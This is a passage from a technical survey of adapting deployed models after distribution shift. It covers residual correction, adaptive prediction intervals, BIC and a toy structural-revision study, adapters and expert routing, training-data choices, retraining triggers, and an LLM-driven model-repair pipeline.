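Once a bad value has entered the running sums, the program cannot remove it. The standard weather file has 81 cells containing −9999, the code for a missing reading. Fujimoto and Nishi's corrector includes a guard that skips any block whose squared errors are more than 100 times their usual size for that variable, and also caps the size of each correction. On the weather file, the mean squared error was 8.0 times the frozen model's without the guard and 7.9% below the frozen model's with it.

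The guard also skips genuine extremes, and in one traffic test it reduced the gain by about two percentage points. Skipped blocks do not update the record of what is usual, so if a lasting change made errors large enough to trigger the guard, the corrector would never adapt.

Another way to limit harm is to apply a correction only where it has already proved useful. In *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025) use validation data to compare three options for each variable and forecast step: keeping the frozen forecast, adding a ridge correction, or adding both a ridge correction and a small neural network. They keep using the option with the lowest validation error, but return to the frozen forecast if the gain is too small.

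On one transformer dataset, the frozen model's mean squared error was 0.396. Applying the full correction everywhere raised it to 0.467, while the selective rule lowered it to 0.378. The full correction matched or improved the frozen model's accuracy for only 8% of the combinations of variable and forecast step, compared with 80% for the selective rule. Across seven datasets and four frozen models, the selective rule reduced the average error in 26 of 28 cases. The largest reduction was 21%, on road traffic.

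The rule relies on validation data that resemble later conditions. In a test with a longer forecast period, a ridge correction that had passed validation raised the error from 0.487 to 0.492. Because the rule makes choices for hundreds of variables and forecast steps, some corrections will also pass by luck. Xie and colleagues' choices stay fixed, so they need no outcomes after deployment, which suits a model whose outcomes arrive very late. But a correction that stops working also stays in place, whereas Kim and colleagues' weights can move back to the frozen model.

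### Prediction intervals that react to misses

Many forecasters also publish a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. A fixed range misses that target when errors change. On ordinary days, a range of 3.3 GW either side of the electricity forecast covers 90% of outcomes, but on hot days, when the forecast has a 3 GW bias, the same range covers only 56%.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the range after every outcome. Kim and colleagues use a variant that changes the half-width q directly:

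new q = old q + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and γ sets the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 1 GW, a miss widens the range by 0.9 GW on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.1 GW. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

Adding up the updates over T outcomes shows why this works without any assumption about the shape of the errors:

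actual miss rate = α + (final q − initial q) / (γT)

The half-width cannot grow forever, because a range wide enough to contain every outcome produces only hits, which make it narrow. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T increases, but it can still be large over a short period. If the half-width grows by 3 GW over 100 days, the miss rate for those days is 13%.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, adaptive ranges around the combined forecast scored better than fixed ranges in all seven electricity zones, on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. In Portugal, the adaptive ranges covered 79% of outcomes, short of the 90% target, while the fixed ranges covered 68%.

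Wider ranges do not remove a bias. To cover 90% of hot days, the uncorrected forecast needs a half-width of about 5.6 GW. With an offset estimated from four hot days, it needs only 3.7 GW. The 90% target is also an average over all days, so coverage can be lower on hot days. In a hundred-day summer with twenty hot days scattered through it, a half-width of 4 GW would cover 90% of days overall, but 95% of ordinary days and only 69% of hot ones.

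## Adding parameters: when anomalies justify a more complex model

When errors keep recurring, a team can ignore them as noise, store each one as an exception, or adopt a richer model family that explains them together. Suppose the electricity engineers store a 3 GW correction for each temperature at which the forecaster has failed, so far 34, 35 and 36 °C. The list grows with every new temperature, and it has no entry for the first 37-degree day, so that forecast is 3 GW too low again. The rule "add 3 GW above 33 °C" covers that day and needs only two numbers, however many hot days follow. For a one-off exception, such as a missing public holiday, a single entry is enough because a rule would have nothing further to predict.

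### The penalty for an extra parameter

An extra parameter never makes the best fit to past data worse, because the fitting program can always set it to zero. Comparing models by fit alone would therefore always favour the richer one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, adds a penalty. It prefers the richer model only if

gain in log-likelihood > (k/2) ln n

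where k is the number of extra parameters and n is the number of observations. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all observations, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With 1,000 observations, one extra parameter must raise it by more than ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.5.

The penalty comes from averaging the model's fit over every value the parameter could have had before the data arrived. With n observations, only values within about 1/√n of the best one fit well. These values make up a share of the possible range proportional to 1/√n, whose logarithm is −½ ln n.

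Suppose the engineers have 1,000 days of data and consider adding an offset for hot days. If residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 2 GW, an average hot-day residual of 3 GW raises the log-likelihood by 3²/(2 × 2²) = 1.125 per hot day. Three hot days give 3.4, just short of the BIC penalty, and four give 4.5. If the average residual were 0.5 GW, the engineers would need 111 hot days to justify the offset. The squared-error calculation for intercept correction shows that an offset of that size starts to help after 16 hot days, so BIC requires much more data for small effects.

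BIC does not account for the effort of searching a richer model family or for how long the team will use the resulting model. Li and colleagues designed the Structural Revision Environment, an artificial world of noisy labels, to study how both factors should affect the decision to add parameters.

### The Structural Revision Environment

The learner predicts the labels of 16 inputs, with 8% of the labels flipped at random. It starts with threshold rules and can expand to a richer family that includes intervals. The true rule is a plain threshold in 40% of episodes, a threshold with one or two exceptions in 20%, a threshold that moves once in 15%, and an interval in 25%. The learner is not told which type of rule applies.

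An episode lasts 40 rounds. In each round the learner gives a probability for the label of one input, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and 0.5 scores −0.69. Until all 16 inputs have appeared, each round has a 35% chance of repeating an earlier one. After that, every round repeats one. The learner can therefore check whether an anomaly repeats. It is also given the number of rounds remaining and the penalty for each action, in the same units as the score.

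| Action | Effect | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keep predicting with threshold rules, allowing for one move of the threshold | 0 |
| Patch | Predict one anomalous input only from the labels seen at that input | 0.1 to 2 (default 0.5) |
| Expand | Predict with all four types of explanation, including intervals, from now on | 0.5 to 16 (default 4) |
| Defer | See the label of the next input, which the program has announced, before choosing | 0.1 |

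The probabilities in this world show how quickly a rule becomes the better explanation. The table gives the penalty, in nats, for explaining anomalies at the top of the range, relative to a plain threshold with no anomalies. Each extra 2.3 nats makes an explanation ten times less probable.

| Evidence | Noise | Exceptions | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, anomalous once | 2.44 | 3.86 | 2.48 |
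| One input, anomalous twice | 4.88 | 3.86 | 2.48 |
| Two inputs, each anomalous twice | 9.77 | 6.61 | 2.48 |

Explaining anomalies as noise adds a penalty of ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 nats per observation, and a second exception adds another 2.75. The penalty for the interval applies only once. However, the interval fits only if the anomalies fill the top of the range. If only input 9 is anomalous, no interval can explain it.

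### When expanding repays its price

A rule can be the more probable explanation and still not be worth adopting. Li and colleagues derive the condition by comparing expansion with a patch. Both fit the anomalies already seen about equally well, so expansion gains mainly at inputs that the rule predicts and the patch does not cover. Let

- n be the number of those inputs;
- g be the average score per round that the patched learner loses at one of them, which is the share of future rounds that fall on the input times the loss whenever they do;
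- H be the number of rounds left;
- c_E and c_p be the prices of expanding and patching.

Expansion then gains ng per round and ngH over the remaining rounds. It costs c_E − c_p more than a patch. It is therefore the better choice when

n g H > c_E − c_p

When the rule gives label 0 a probability of 92% and the patched learner gives it 8%, the expected loss is 0.84 × 2.44 = 2.05 nats. If one round in 16 falls on that input, g is 0.13. In the environment, g is lower, between 0.08 and 0.11, partly because the learner is not yet certain of the rule.

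With two anomalous inputs, n is about 2 and g about 0.08. At the default settings, the penalty for expansion is 3.5 nats larger than the penalty for a patch. Expansion gains about 1.6 nats if 10 rounds remain and about 4.8 if 30 remain, so it is better than a patch only in the longer case. The formula is approximate, but across 90 histories in this world and two others, the exact boundary was typically 0.98 times the predicted one.

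The number of anomalies matters mainly because it suggests how many inputs the rule covers. Li and colleagues placed two anomalous inputs at the ends of a region and left the inputs between them unseen. When the region grew from two inputs to five, still with two anomalies, the largest justified difference in complexity rose from 0.14 to 0.68 nats per remaining round.

The size of a single error is a poor guide to whether a model needs more parameters. In one of the other worlds, labels take 16 values, so an error can be large or small. When one large deviation did not repeat, the best response was to ignore it, however small the penalty for complexity. A deviation that recurred at one input justified a patch, and deviations that shared a condition justified expanding the model. The total deviation was the same in all three cases, and the single large deviation was the most surprising observation.

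### One history with several best actions

In one worked example, the learner has seen 16 labels, and a threshold at 4 fits all of them except two at input 15. The learner has not seen input 16. An interval has a probability of 71% and an exception 21%. Input 16 would get label 0 under an interval that ends at 14, but label 1 under a threshold at 4 with an exception at 15.

Suppose expansion costs 4, 30 rounds remain and the next input is 16. The expected total scores, after prices, are:

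| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Stay | −15.62 |
| Expand | −13.32 |
| Patch | −12.86 |
| Defer | −12.53 |

Deferring is best because the next label will help distinguish the two explanations. If the next input is 2 instead, every explanation predicts the same label, so waiting doesn't help and the best action is to expand. With input 16 next, raising the penalty for expansion from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to deferring and then to patching. Increasing the remaining rounds from 5 to 40 changes the best action from patching to deferring, although the evidence is the same in all these cases.

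An alarm with a fixed threshold cannot make these distinctions. Li and colleagues tested a policy that expands the model when an e-process, the running measure of evidence used for monitoring, reaches a set level. They compared it with a reference policy that calculates the probability of every possible rule. The table shows the average score lost per episode across 120 combinations of prices and episode lengths.

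| Policy | Loss relative to the reference (nats) |
|---|---|
| Never revise | 1.29 |
| E-process with one fixed threshold | 1.19 |
| E-process with a new threshold for each combination | 0.42 |
| Best policy using only simple counts of anomalies | 0.24 |
| Small Transformer trained on the score alone | 0.09 |

The fixed threshold did little better than never revising, mostly because it kept expanding the model when the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. An e-process still limits false alarms, but an alarm does not by itself justify a richer model.

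### What trained models learned to do

The small Transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, had about 5 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained some to copy the reference policy and others only to maximise the score. Both groups learned when to expand, responding to prices and remaining rounds almost exactly as the reference policy did. They learned patching less well. In episodes with exceptions, the reference policy patched without expanding 41% of the time, compared with 9% for the Transformers trained on the score alone. At prices outside the training range, all the Transformers responded to price only about half as strongly as they should have.

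The researchers also tested existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, without training them on the task. They used pairs of histories that threshold rules fit equally well, but an interval could explain the anomalies in only one history of each pair. With three anomalous inputs, the models' predictions differed between the two histories by only 0.09 to 0.43 times as much as those of exact Bayesian inference. Even for a Bayesian learner that gave intervals a prior probability of 0.5%, this ratio would have been above 0.80. The models also changed their predictions at inputs well inside the interval, as a learner would if it inferred that the threshold had moved.

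The evidence hardly affected which actions the models chose. In 10 of 13 models, expanding was never the most probable action at the points where the reference expanded, although the predictions had moved towards the interval rule at more than half of those points. Li and colleagues then added the expected gain per round to the prompt. All the models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but the price and the number of rounds left had little effect on 11 of them.

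Reasoning before answering corrected that second problem: three models that did so weighed a stated gain against the price and remaining rounds in about the right proportions. Without the stated gain, reasoning helped little. Only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning on these prompts, typically writing about 14,000 tokens. When expansion cost 1, it expanded with 10% probability in interval episodes, compared with 93% for the reference. It could use an estimate of the gain but did not work one out from the history.

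These results come from a very small world with 16 inputs, two labels and one richer family, which makes exact calculation possible. The program also supplies the prices and the number of remaining rounds, which a real team would have to estimate. The language models are small by 2026 standards. Models with 32 billion parameters did not use the history to separate the four types of episode either, but the experiment gives no evidence about the largest models.

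### Adapters and networks that grow

Using a richer model family in a large neural network usually means adding parameters, and engineers rarely know in advance which rule the new parameters should represent. BIC is a poor guide here because its derivation assumes that the data determine each parameter, but many different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same predictions. Engineers instead rely on held-out data or on measures of how unfamiliar the new data are.

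They can protect the old behaviour by freezing the existing parameters and training only the new ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, distinguish methods that reserve parts of a fixed network for each task, such as PackNet, from methods that add modules, such as progressive networks. An adapter is a small added module beside an existing layer. If the frozen layer computes M(x), the layer with its adapter computes

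M(x) + W_up · ReLU(W_down · x)

W_down compresses the input x to a few numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_up expands the result to the original size. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a compressed size of 8, the two matrices hold 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in a full matrix. An adapter changes the calculation inside a model, unlike a corrector, which changes only the final output. Switching the adapter off restores the network's old output exactly.

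*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added adapters to a robot control model that has about 200 million parameters and turns camera images and written instructions into movements. For each task, a small network called an autoencoder learns to reproduce the internal signals typical of that task. When a new task arrives, the program measures how badly the old autoencoders reproduce its signals. It adds an adapter to a layer only if every old autoencoder's error is well above its normal level, and otherwise reuses the adapter of the most similar task. Every task still gets at least one new adapter. During use, the program activates the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the smallest error.

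The researchers trained the model on 90 simulated tasks and then taught it 10 longer ones in sequence. After each new task, they measured its success on the old tasks again.

| Method | Success right after learning a task | Average later drop on that task | Average success throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole model on each new task | 76.1% | 74.7 points | 22.4% |
| Retraining on half new and half old data | 76.6% | 22.7 points | 60.5% |
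| CLARE | 75.0% | 1.9 points | 75.1% |

CLARE learned new tasks about as well as full retraining and kept nearly all of its earlier skills while adding about 2% more parameters per task. PackNet, which has to fit every task into the original parameters, had an average success of 4.8%. On a real robot with five tasks, CLARE averaged 63% and retraining on mixed data averaged 51%, but this test had only ten trials per task at each stage.

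If a model added an adapter for every task, its adapters would accumulate like a list of exceptions. A higher threshold for adding one limits this growth. In a larger version of the robot model, raising the threshold from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 and lowered performance only slightly. The placement of the new parameters mattered more. Adapters in the layer that processes observations gave an average success rate of 75.1%, compared with 41.8% for adapters in the layers that produce movements.

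Other methods use different criteria to decide when to grow. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) estimates how much of the new data's internal signals the existing network cannot rebuild by recombining its own. The method adds 64 channels (extra internal signals) if this score is above 0.2, and none otherwise. The paper treats a high score as evidence, not proof, that the network needs more capacity, because the old parts may still partly compensate. *LACE* (2026) widens a network when its training loss rises sharply and stays high.

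Measures based only on a network's internal signals cannot detect a pure concept shift. A rise in the loss can reveal such a shift, but a long run of corrupted labels also keeps the loss high, and a network enlarged in response would fit the faulty data.

### Experts for different regimes

A team can also train several modules, called experts, and use a gate to set how much each one contributes under current conditions. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye, 2026) uses this design to predict how much the prices of 1,027 American stocks would fluctuate over the next five days. A base network is trained first and then frozen. Four small experts learn corrections to its forecast, and the gate sets their weights using each stock's features and two measures of current volatility. The experts' last layers start at zero, so the system gives exactly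 the base forecast when the experts' training begins.

The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility, and how many of 30 training runs failed badly on a standard volatility loss.

| Model | Rank correlation | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network of about the same total size | 0.5421 | 3 |
| The same network with the volatility measures as inputs | 0.5378 | 30 |
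| Experts without a frozen base | 0.5413 | 24 |
| Frozen base and experts, gate without the volatility measures | 0.5466 | 1 |
| Frozen base and experts, gate with the volatility measures | 0.5469 | 0 |
| As above, but with only one expert active at a time | 0.5448 | 1 |

Most of the benefit came from freezing the base and starting the experts at zero. When the experts started with random values, 13 runs failed. Regime information added almost nothing to accuracy when the gate used it, and reduced it when fed directly into the forecasting network. The advantage over the single network was about four times its average on the most volatile tenth of days, but below average within ten days of a regime change.

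When it is uncertain which regime will apply, blending the two regimes' predictions can give a lower expected squared error than switching between them. Suppose tomorrow has a 40% chance of exceeding 33 °C, the point above which the electricity forecaster has its 3 GW bias. A hard switch uses the likelier regime and applies no correction, so the expected squared error is 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6 GW². Adding 40% of the correction, or 1.2 GW, lowers it to 4 + 9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 6.16 GW².

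Gates also differ in the information they use. Some raise an expert's weight after it has done well recently, as Kim and colleagues' forecast combination does. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that a short run of good or bad results may be due to chance rather than a new regime. Other gates infer the regime from current conditions. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same frozen experts, each trained on one regime. The gate that used current conditions had much lower errors, both overall and after regime changes. This advantage depends on having specialised experts, but experts trained on a mixture of regimes tended to become generalists.

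### When the switch picks the wrong expert

Using the hot-day correction on an ordinary day would make that day's forecast 3 GW too high on average. In real networks, choosing the wrong expert does less harm when the experts are similar. *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) describes a system that sent every question from one reading test to the adapter for a later version of the same test. The system still scored 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the right adapter.

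*COMET* (2026), a method for models that link images and text, sent 2.6% of test inputs to an expert other than the best one. That expert still classified 52.5% of them correctly, so only about 1.2% of the test set was both misdirected and misclassified. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) studied image classifiers with separate experts for different kinds of images. Choosing the wrong expert lowered accuracy by at most 2.62 percentage points, while the experts' own error rates were between 5% and 31%, so improving the experts would help more than improving how they are chosen.

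The balance reverses when each task has its own set of classes, because choosing the wrong task then rules out the correct label. In *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), telling the classifier which task an image belonged to corrected around 80% of its errors on average across five datasets. Part of that gain is automatic, because knowing the task also leaves fewer classes to choose from.

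Published accuracy figures for switches can be too high. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Saturation*, found that common tests for models that read images and text contain only 4 to 10 tasks, and that the wording of the questions often reveals the task. One method chose the right adapter 99.76% of the time on such a test. On the researchers' harder test, which has 34 tasks and more uniform wording, the methods they compared generally chose the right adapter less often. Improved switches raised the share of correct choices by up to 16.3 percentage points and the overall score by up to 4.6.

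Freezing the experts does not protect the switch, which has to learn about every new task. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier trained on one large collection and then on a second, with a separate adapter for each. After the second round, its AUC on the first collection fell only from 0.752 to 0.740. The first collection's adapter had not changed, so the switch probably caused the drop. When the switch was trained without stored examples of earlier internal signals, it identified the right collection only 13.1% of the time, averaged over the two, compared with 50% for guessing. With stored examples, it was right 65.3% of the time.

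## Adding data and retraining

New parameters are only as good as the data that fit them. The electricity forecaster's training summer had two days above 33 °C, and a hot-day offset estimated from two days has a standard error of 2/√2, or 1.4 GW. With twenty hot days the standard error falls to 0.45 GW. A team can change the training data in five main ways:

- Collect more examples from the failing regime.
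- Give the existing examples from that regime more weight.
- Generate synthetic examples of it.
- Drop old data and train on a shorter, more recent window.
- Refit the model on everything, old and new.

### Collecting, reweighting and generating examples

New examples add the most information when they come from conditions where the model fails. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates the search for such examples for image models. A multimodal model tags images with attributes such as background and lighting, and a program ranks the combinations of tags on which the vision model does worst. The system then tags a pool of unused images and prioritizes those that match the worst combinations. Chen and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by gaps in the data, which more examples can fill, from errors caused by the task itself, such as hidden objects or low resolution. More examples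 cannot restore the detail missing from those images.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on chosen examples so that errors on them affect the fit more. It adds no information, because counting two hot days ten times doesn't give the model any new hot days to learn from. Reweighting helps mainly when the model family is too simple to fit every regime at once. Suppose the engineers can only add the same number to every forecast. In a hundred-day summer with two hot days, least squares sets that number to about 0.06 GW. If the next summer has twenty hot days, the expected squared error is 5.77, barely below the 5.8 of the uncorrected forecast. Weighting the two hot days to count for 20% of the data raises the number to about 0.6 GW and lowers the error to 5.55. A separate offset for hot days would lower it to 4.4, even if it were estimated from only those two days.

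Synthetic examples can cover conditions that seldom occur, but they reflect the assumptions used to produce them. If the engineers simulate hot days by extending the straight line that fits mild ones, the new examples will repeat the 3 GW error. Adding examples written by another model can also lower performance. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, report that adding programming solutions written by GPT-4.1 to a small model's training set lowered its score from 96.9% to 94.5%. They attribute the drop to a clash between the style of those solutions and the small model's own.

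### When added data make a model worse

Adding more real data can also make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using four public collections from different hospitals. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and tested both versions on both hospitals. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 43% of cases, although it made the training data more similar to the test data.

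Adding images from a second hospital can make a network less accurate for some patients by giving it a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of one hospital's images and 1.3% of another's, so in the combined data, knowing the hospital helps to predict pneumonia. Networks can recognise a hospital from artifacts in its images. A network that uses this shortcut does better on sick patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and worse on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where accuracy fell for the worst-performing group. Discarding images until pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals removes the correlation. This often helped, but in some cases training on the balanced data gave worse results than training on one hospital's images or on all the images from both.

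A second hospital can also have different patients or practices. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. For one hospital, a logistic regression trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding the same amount from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and counted the hospitals as more similar when the classifier did worse. Differences in age, race and sex did not significantly predict which data would help.

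These differences in AUC are small, and each test set had only 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. The effect also depends on the model. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with added data from the three least similar hospitals.

### How much history to keep

Old data from the same source raise a similar problem after a concept shift. Suppose the engineers have m hot days from before a wave of air-conditioner purchases and n from after it, and the purchases raised hot-day demand by d GW. If they estimate one offset from all the days, the estimate is too low by d × m/(m + n) on average. Its expected squared error is

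(d × m/(m + n))² + σ²/(m + n)

The first term is the bias from the old data, and the second is the variance, where σ² is 4 GW². Discarding the old days removes the bias but leaves a variance of σ²/n. The table gives the error in GW² with ten old hot days.

| New hot days | Discard the old days | Keep them, d = 1 GW | Keep them, d = 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.04 |
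| 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

After a 1 GW shift, the data from before the shift is worth keeping until seven days of new data have arrived. After a 2 GW shift, keeping all of the old data is already worse than dropping it when only two new days are available.

If demand drifts steadily instead of jumping, averaging too few or too many recent residuals increases the error. Suppose the hot-day offset grows by 0.2 GW with every hot day. Averaging the last six residuals then gives the lowest squared error, 1.16 GW², compared with 4.04 for the latest residual alone and 4.61 for the last twenty. If the drift is half as fast, the best window is nine hot days. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows more generally that with a drift of at most Δ per step, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so halving the drift lengthens the window by about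 60%.

Engineers rarely know the drift in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) estimates it by comparing each window of data with the shorter windows inside it. If the averages of a long and a short window differ by more than noise would explain, the extra data in the long window probably add bias.

Experiments show that using a shorter history can improve or worsen forecasts. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, forecast Ontario's COVID-19 cases two weeks ahead in late 2023. Models trained on data since March 2022 did better than models that also used earlier periods, when testing and transmission were different. This is one forecast of one series, so the result may not generalize. In *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (2026), five pretrained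 forecasters all had larger errors when given the last 64 financial returns as input instead of the last 256. A simple autoregression, which predicts each return from the previous one, also did slightly worse when fitted to the shorter history. But with either history it did worse than the median of the past 256 returns, so the longer history did not make its forecasts useful.

The best training window can also depend on how far ahead the model predicts. In *Which Past Matters*, Chalvatzis (2026) compared 12 ways of choosing the training months for a network that predicted the returns of up to 1,000 American stocks, refitting it every month for 22 months. A six-month sample that favoured recent months did best for forecasts 5 to 15 minutes ahead, and samples spread evenly over the past did best at one and two hours. These rankings come from the test period itself and may not last. The rank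 correlation between 5-minute forecasts and outcomes, averaged over all 12 models' combined forecasts, fell from 3.72% in early 2025 to 0.28% later that year.

A team can train several models on windows of different lengths instead of choosing one length. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model trained on the last 100 cases adapted fastest after a shift, but one trained on the last 2,000 eventually became more accurate. The paper therefore combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 cases.

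Short training windows fail when past conditions return. A forecaster trained on the previous 90 days would start each summer with no hot days in its data. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) makes a similar argument about the validation data that developers use to choose between models, saying that favouring recent data is right when conditions keep moving away from the past, but not when they return.

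### When retraining pays

Retraining takes staff time and computing power, and the new version may be worse than the old one. Waiting also has a price if the model is out of date. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, turns this into a rule. Retrain when

P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary update / cost of staying stale

In Katz's example, an update costs about $1,000, including four hours of an engineer's time and an allowance for the risk of deployment, and stale forecasts lose $500 a day. If the next routine update is ten days away, a stale model would lose $5,000 by then, so an early update is worthwhile on average when the probability of a shift is above 1,000/5,000 = 20%. If the routine update is four days away, this threshold rises to 50%, and if it is two days away or less, an early update is never worthwhile.

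The evidence from an e-process can help estimate P(shift). Suppose the evidence for a 3 GW bias on hot days has just reached the alarm threshold of 20, and the engineers had initially given such a bias a 1% chance. The odds are then 20 × 1/99, or a probability of 17%, which is just too low to justify retraining. If they had given it a 5% chance because a subsidy for air conditioners had just started, the probability would be 51%.

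The rule assumes that retraining removes the whole loss. If only three hot days were available and the new version would remove half the loss, the saving would be $2,500 and the threshold 40%. The rule also compares acting now with waiting until the next update, but the engineers could reconsider tomorrow with one more outcome. Katz notes that a full calculation would include the value of waiting for evidence, which can change the threshold.

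One writer uses the term "learning debt" for the gap between the deployed model and one that had learned from every outcome so far. An operator can estimate it with a shadow model, a small model refitted often on recent data that makes no live decisions. If the shadow model clearly performs better, the deployed model is out of date. If both perform badly, the problem may lie in the inputs or the data pipeline.

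In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), Katz measures the gap between the updated and deployed models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions when the first is correct. If the updated model expects 43 GW and the deployed one 40 GW, both with a standard deviation of 2 GW, the divergence between their forecasts is 1.125 nats. The hot-day test gains the same amount of evidence on an average day with a 3 GW bias.

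Learning debt can sometimes reveal a shift before the final outcomes are known. Past bookings might show a travel company that customers make 60% of bookings at least 30 days before arrival. If 600 bookings have arrived by then, the company expects 1,000 in total. But if customers have started booking later and the true share is now 40%, the total will be 1,500. The company can detect this change from the timing of new bookings well before it can count the final total.

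Katz tested a policy that retrains when learning debt is unusually high for the age of the deployed model. It adjusts for age because a shadow model keeps learning even when nothing changes. In simulations with a shift, the policy reduced the total of retraining costs and prediction losses by an average of 32% compared with the best fixed schedule, and the total was lower in all 72 settings. Its advantage over a cumulative-sum alarm, which adds up the differences in score between the shadow and deployed models, was only about 2.5%. The alarm did better in most settings when retraining costs were very low. Katz could calculate the divergence exactly because the simulated model was simple, but this is impossible for most deployed models.

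### Scheduled and triggered retraining

A larger experiment seems to contradict Katz's result. Dasari (*When to Retrain*, 2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which a linear classifier received a stream of cases and could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. The old version stayed in use while the new one trained. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and when a drift detector called ADWIN found a change in the errors. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the relation between inputs and outcomes began to change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

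| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also led on average on records of network attacks and on loan defaults. Its deficit under recurring change was not statistically significant.

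The error-threshold policy used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change happened. It retrained when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong, but the normal error rate was about 24%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points over 200 predictions. The threshold was therefore only about one standard error above normal, and checking it after every case made false alarms almost certain. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual change, using only 30% of its budget, because the errors rose too slowly to trigger it.

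The error-threshold policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% when training and deployment took 520 steps instead of 11. The policy could not start a new retraining while one was in progress, so it wasted fewer retrainings. The same delay can halve the number of retrainings done on a schedule. If retraining is due every 500 steps but takes 520, every second one has to be skipped.

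Dasari's results do not show that schedules are better than well-calibrated alarms. Dasari mainly measured accuracy, so a policy gained nothing by leaving retrainings unused, whereas Katz penalized each one. When nothing changed in Katz's simulations, the best fixed schedule retrained about 47 times and the learning-debt policy once or twice. The change in Dasari's streams also always came halfway through, when a schedule still had about half its retrainings left.

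Outcomes were also available immediately, which helps the triggered policies. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) tested a learned policy on flight-delay data, with outcomes arriving late. The policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with about 10% for a fixed schedule, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of delays found, was slightly higher. But balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on delayed and punctual flights, was about 51% under both policies. This is close to guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence about when to update a useful model.

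In Dasari's experiment, the largest effect came from whether the model also took a small training step after every outcome. When it did, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining in any of 54 comparisons. These small steps suit a data stream in which the old relationship between inputs and outcomes has permanently ended and every kind of case keeps arriving.

### Pioneer Agent

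Retraining a model on its logged failures requires choosing which failures are worth learning from. Pioneer Agent, a system by Atreja and colleagues, uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make this choice and repair smaller models. It starts from a log of the small model's answers, with a verdict and a correction for each failure.

1. The agent clusters the failures and labels each cluster as fixable by training or due to something else, such as a badly written prompt or an ambiguous question.
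2. For each fixable cluster, it writes probe inputs designed to cause the same failure and runs the deployed model on them. If the model fails on the probes too, the weakness is systematic.
3. It builds a corrective dataset from the corrected failures and from hard negatives, which are similar inputs with a different correct answer. If the deployed model has already had task-specific training, the agent adds some of those earlier examples to protect old skills.
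4. It retrains from the original base model, never from the last repaired version, and keeps a record of each dataset. The behaviour of each version therefore depends on one known dataset, and the agent can undo a repair by going back to the previous one.
5. It accepts the new version only if it fixes enough failures and gives wrong answers to no more than two of the sampled questions that the old version got right.

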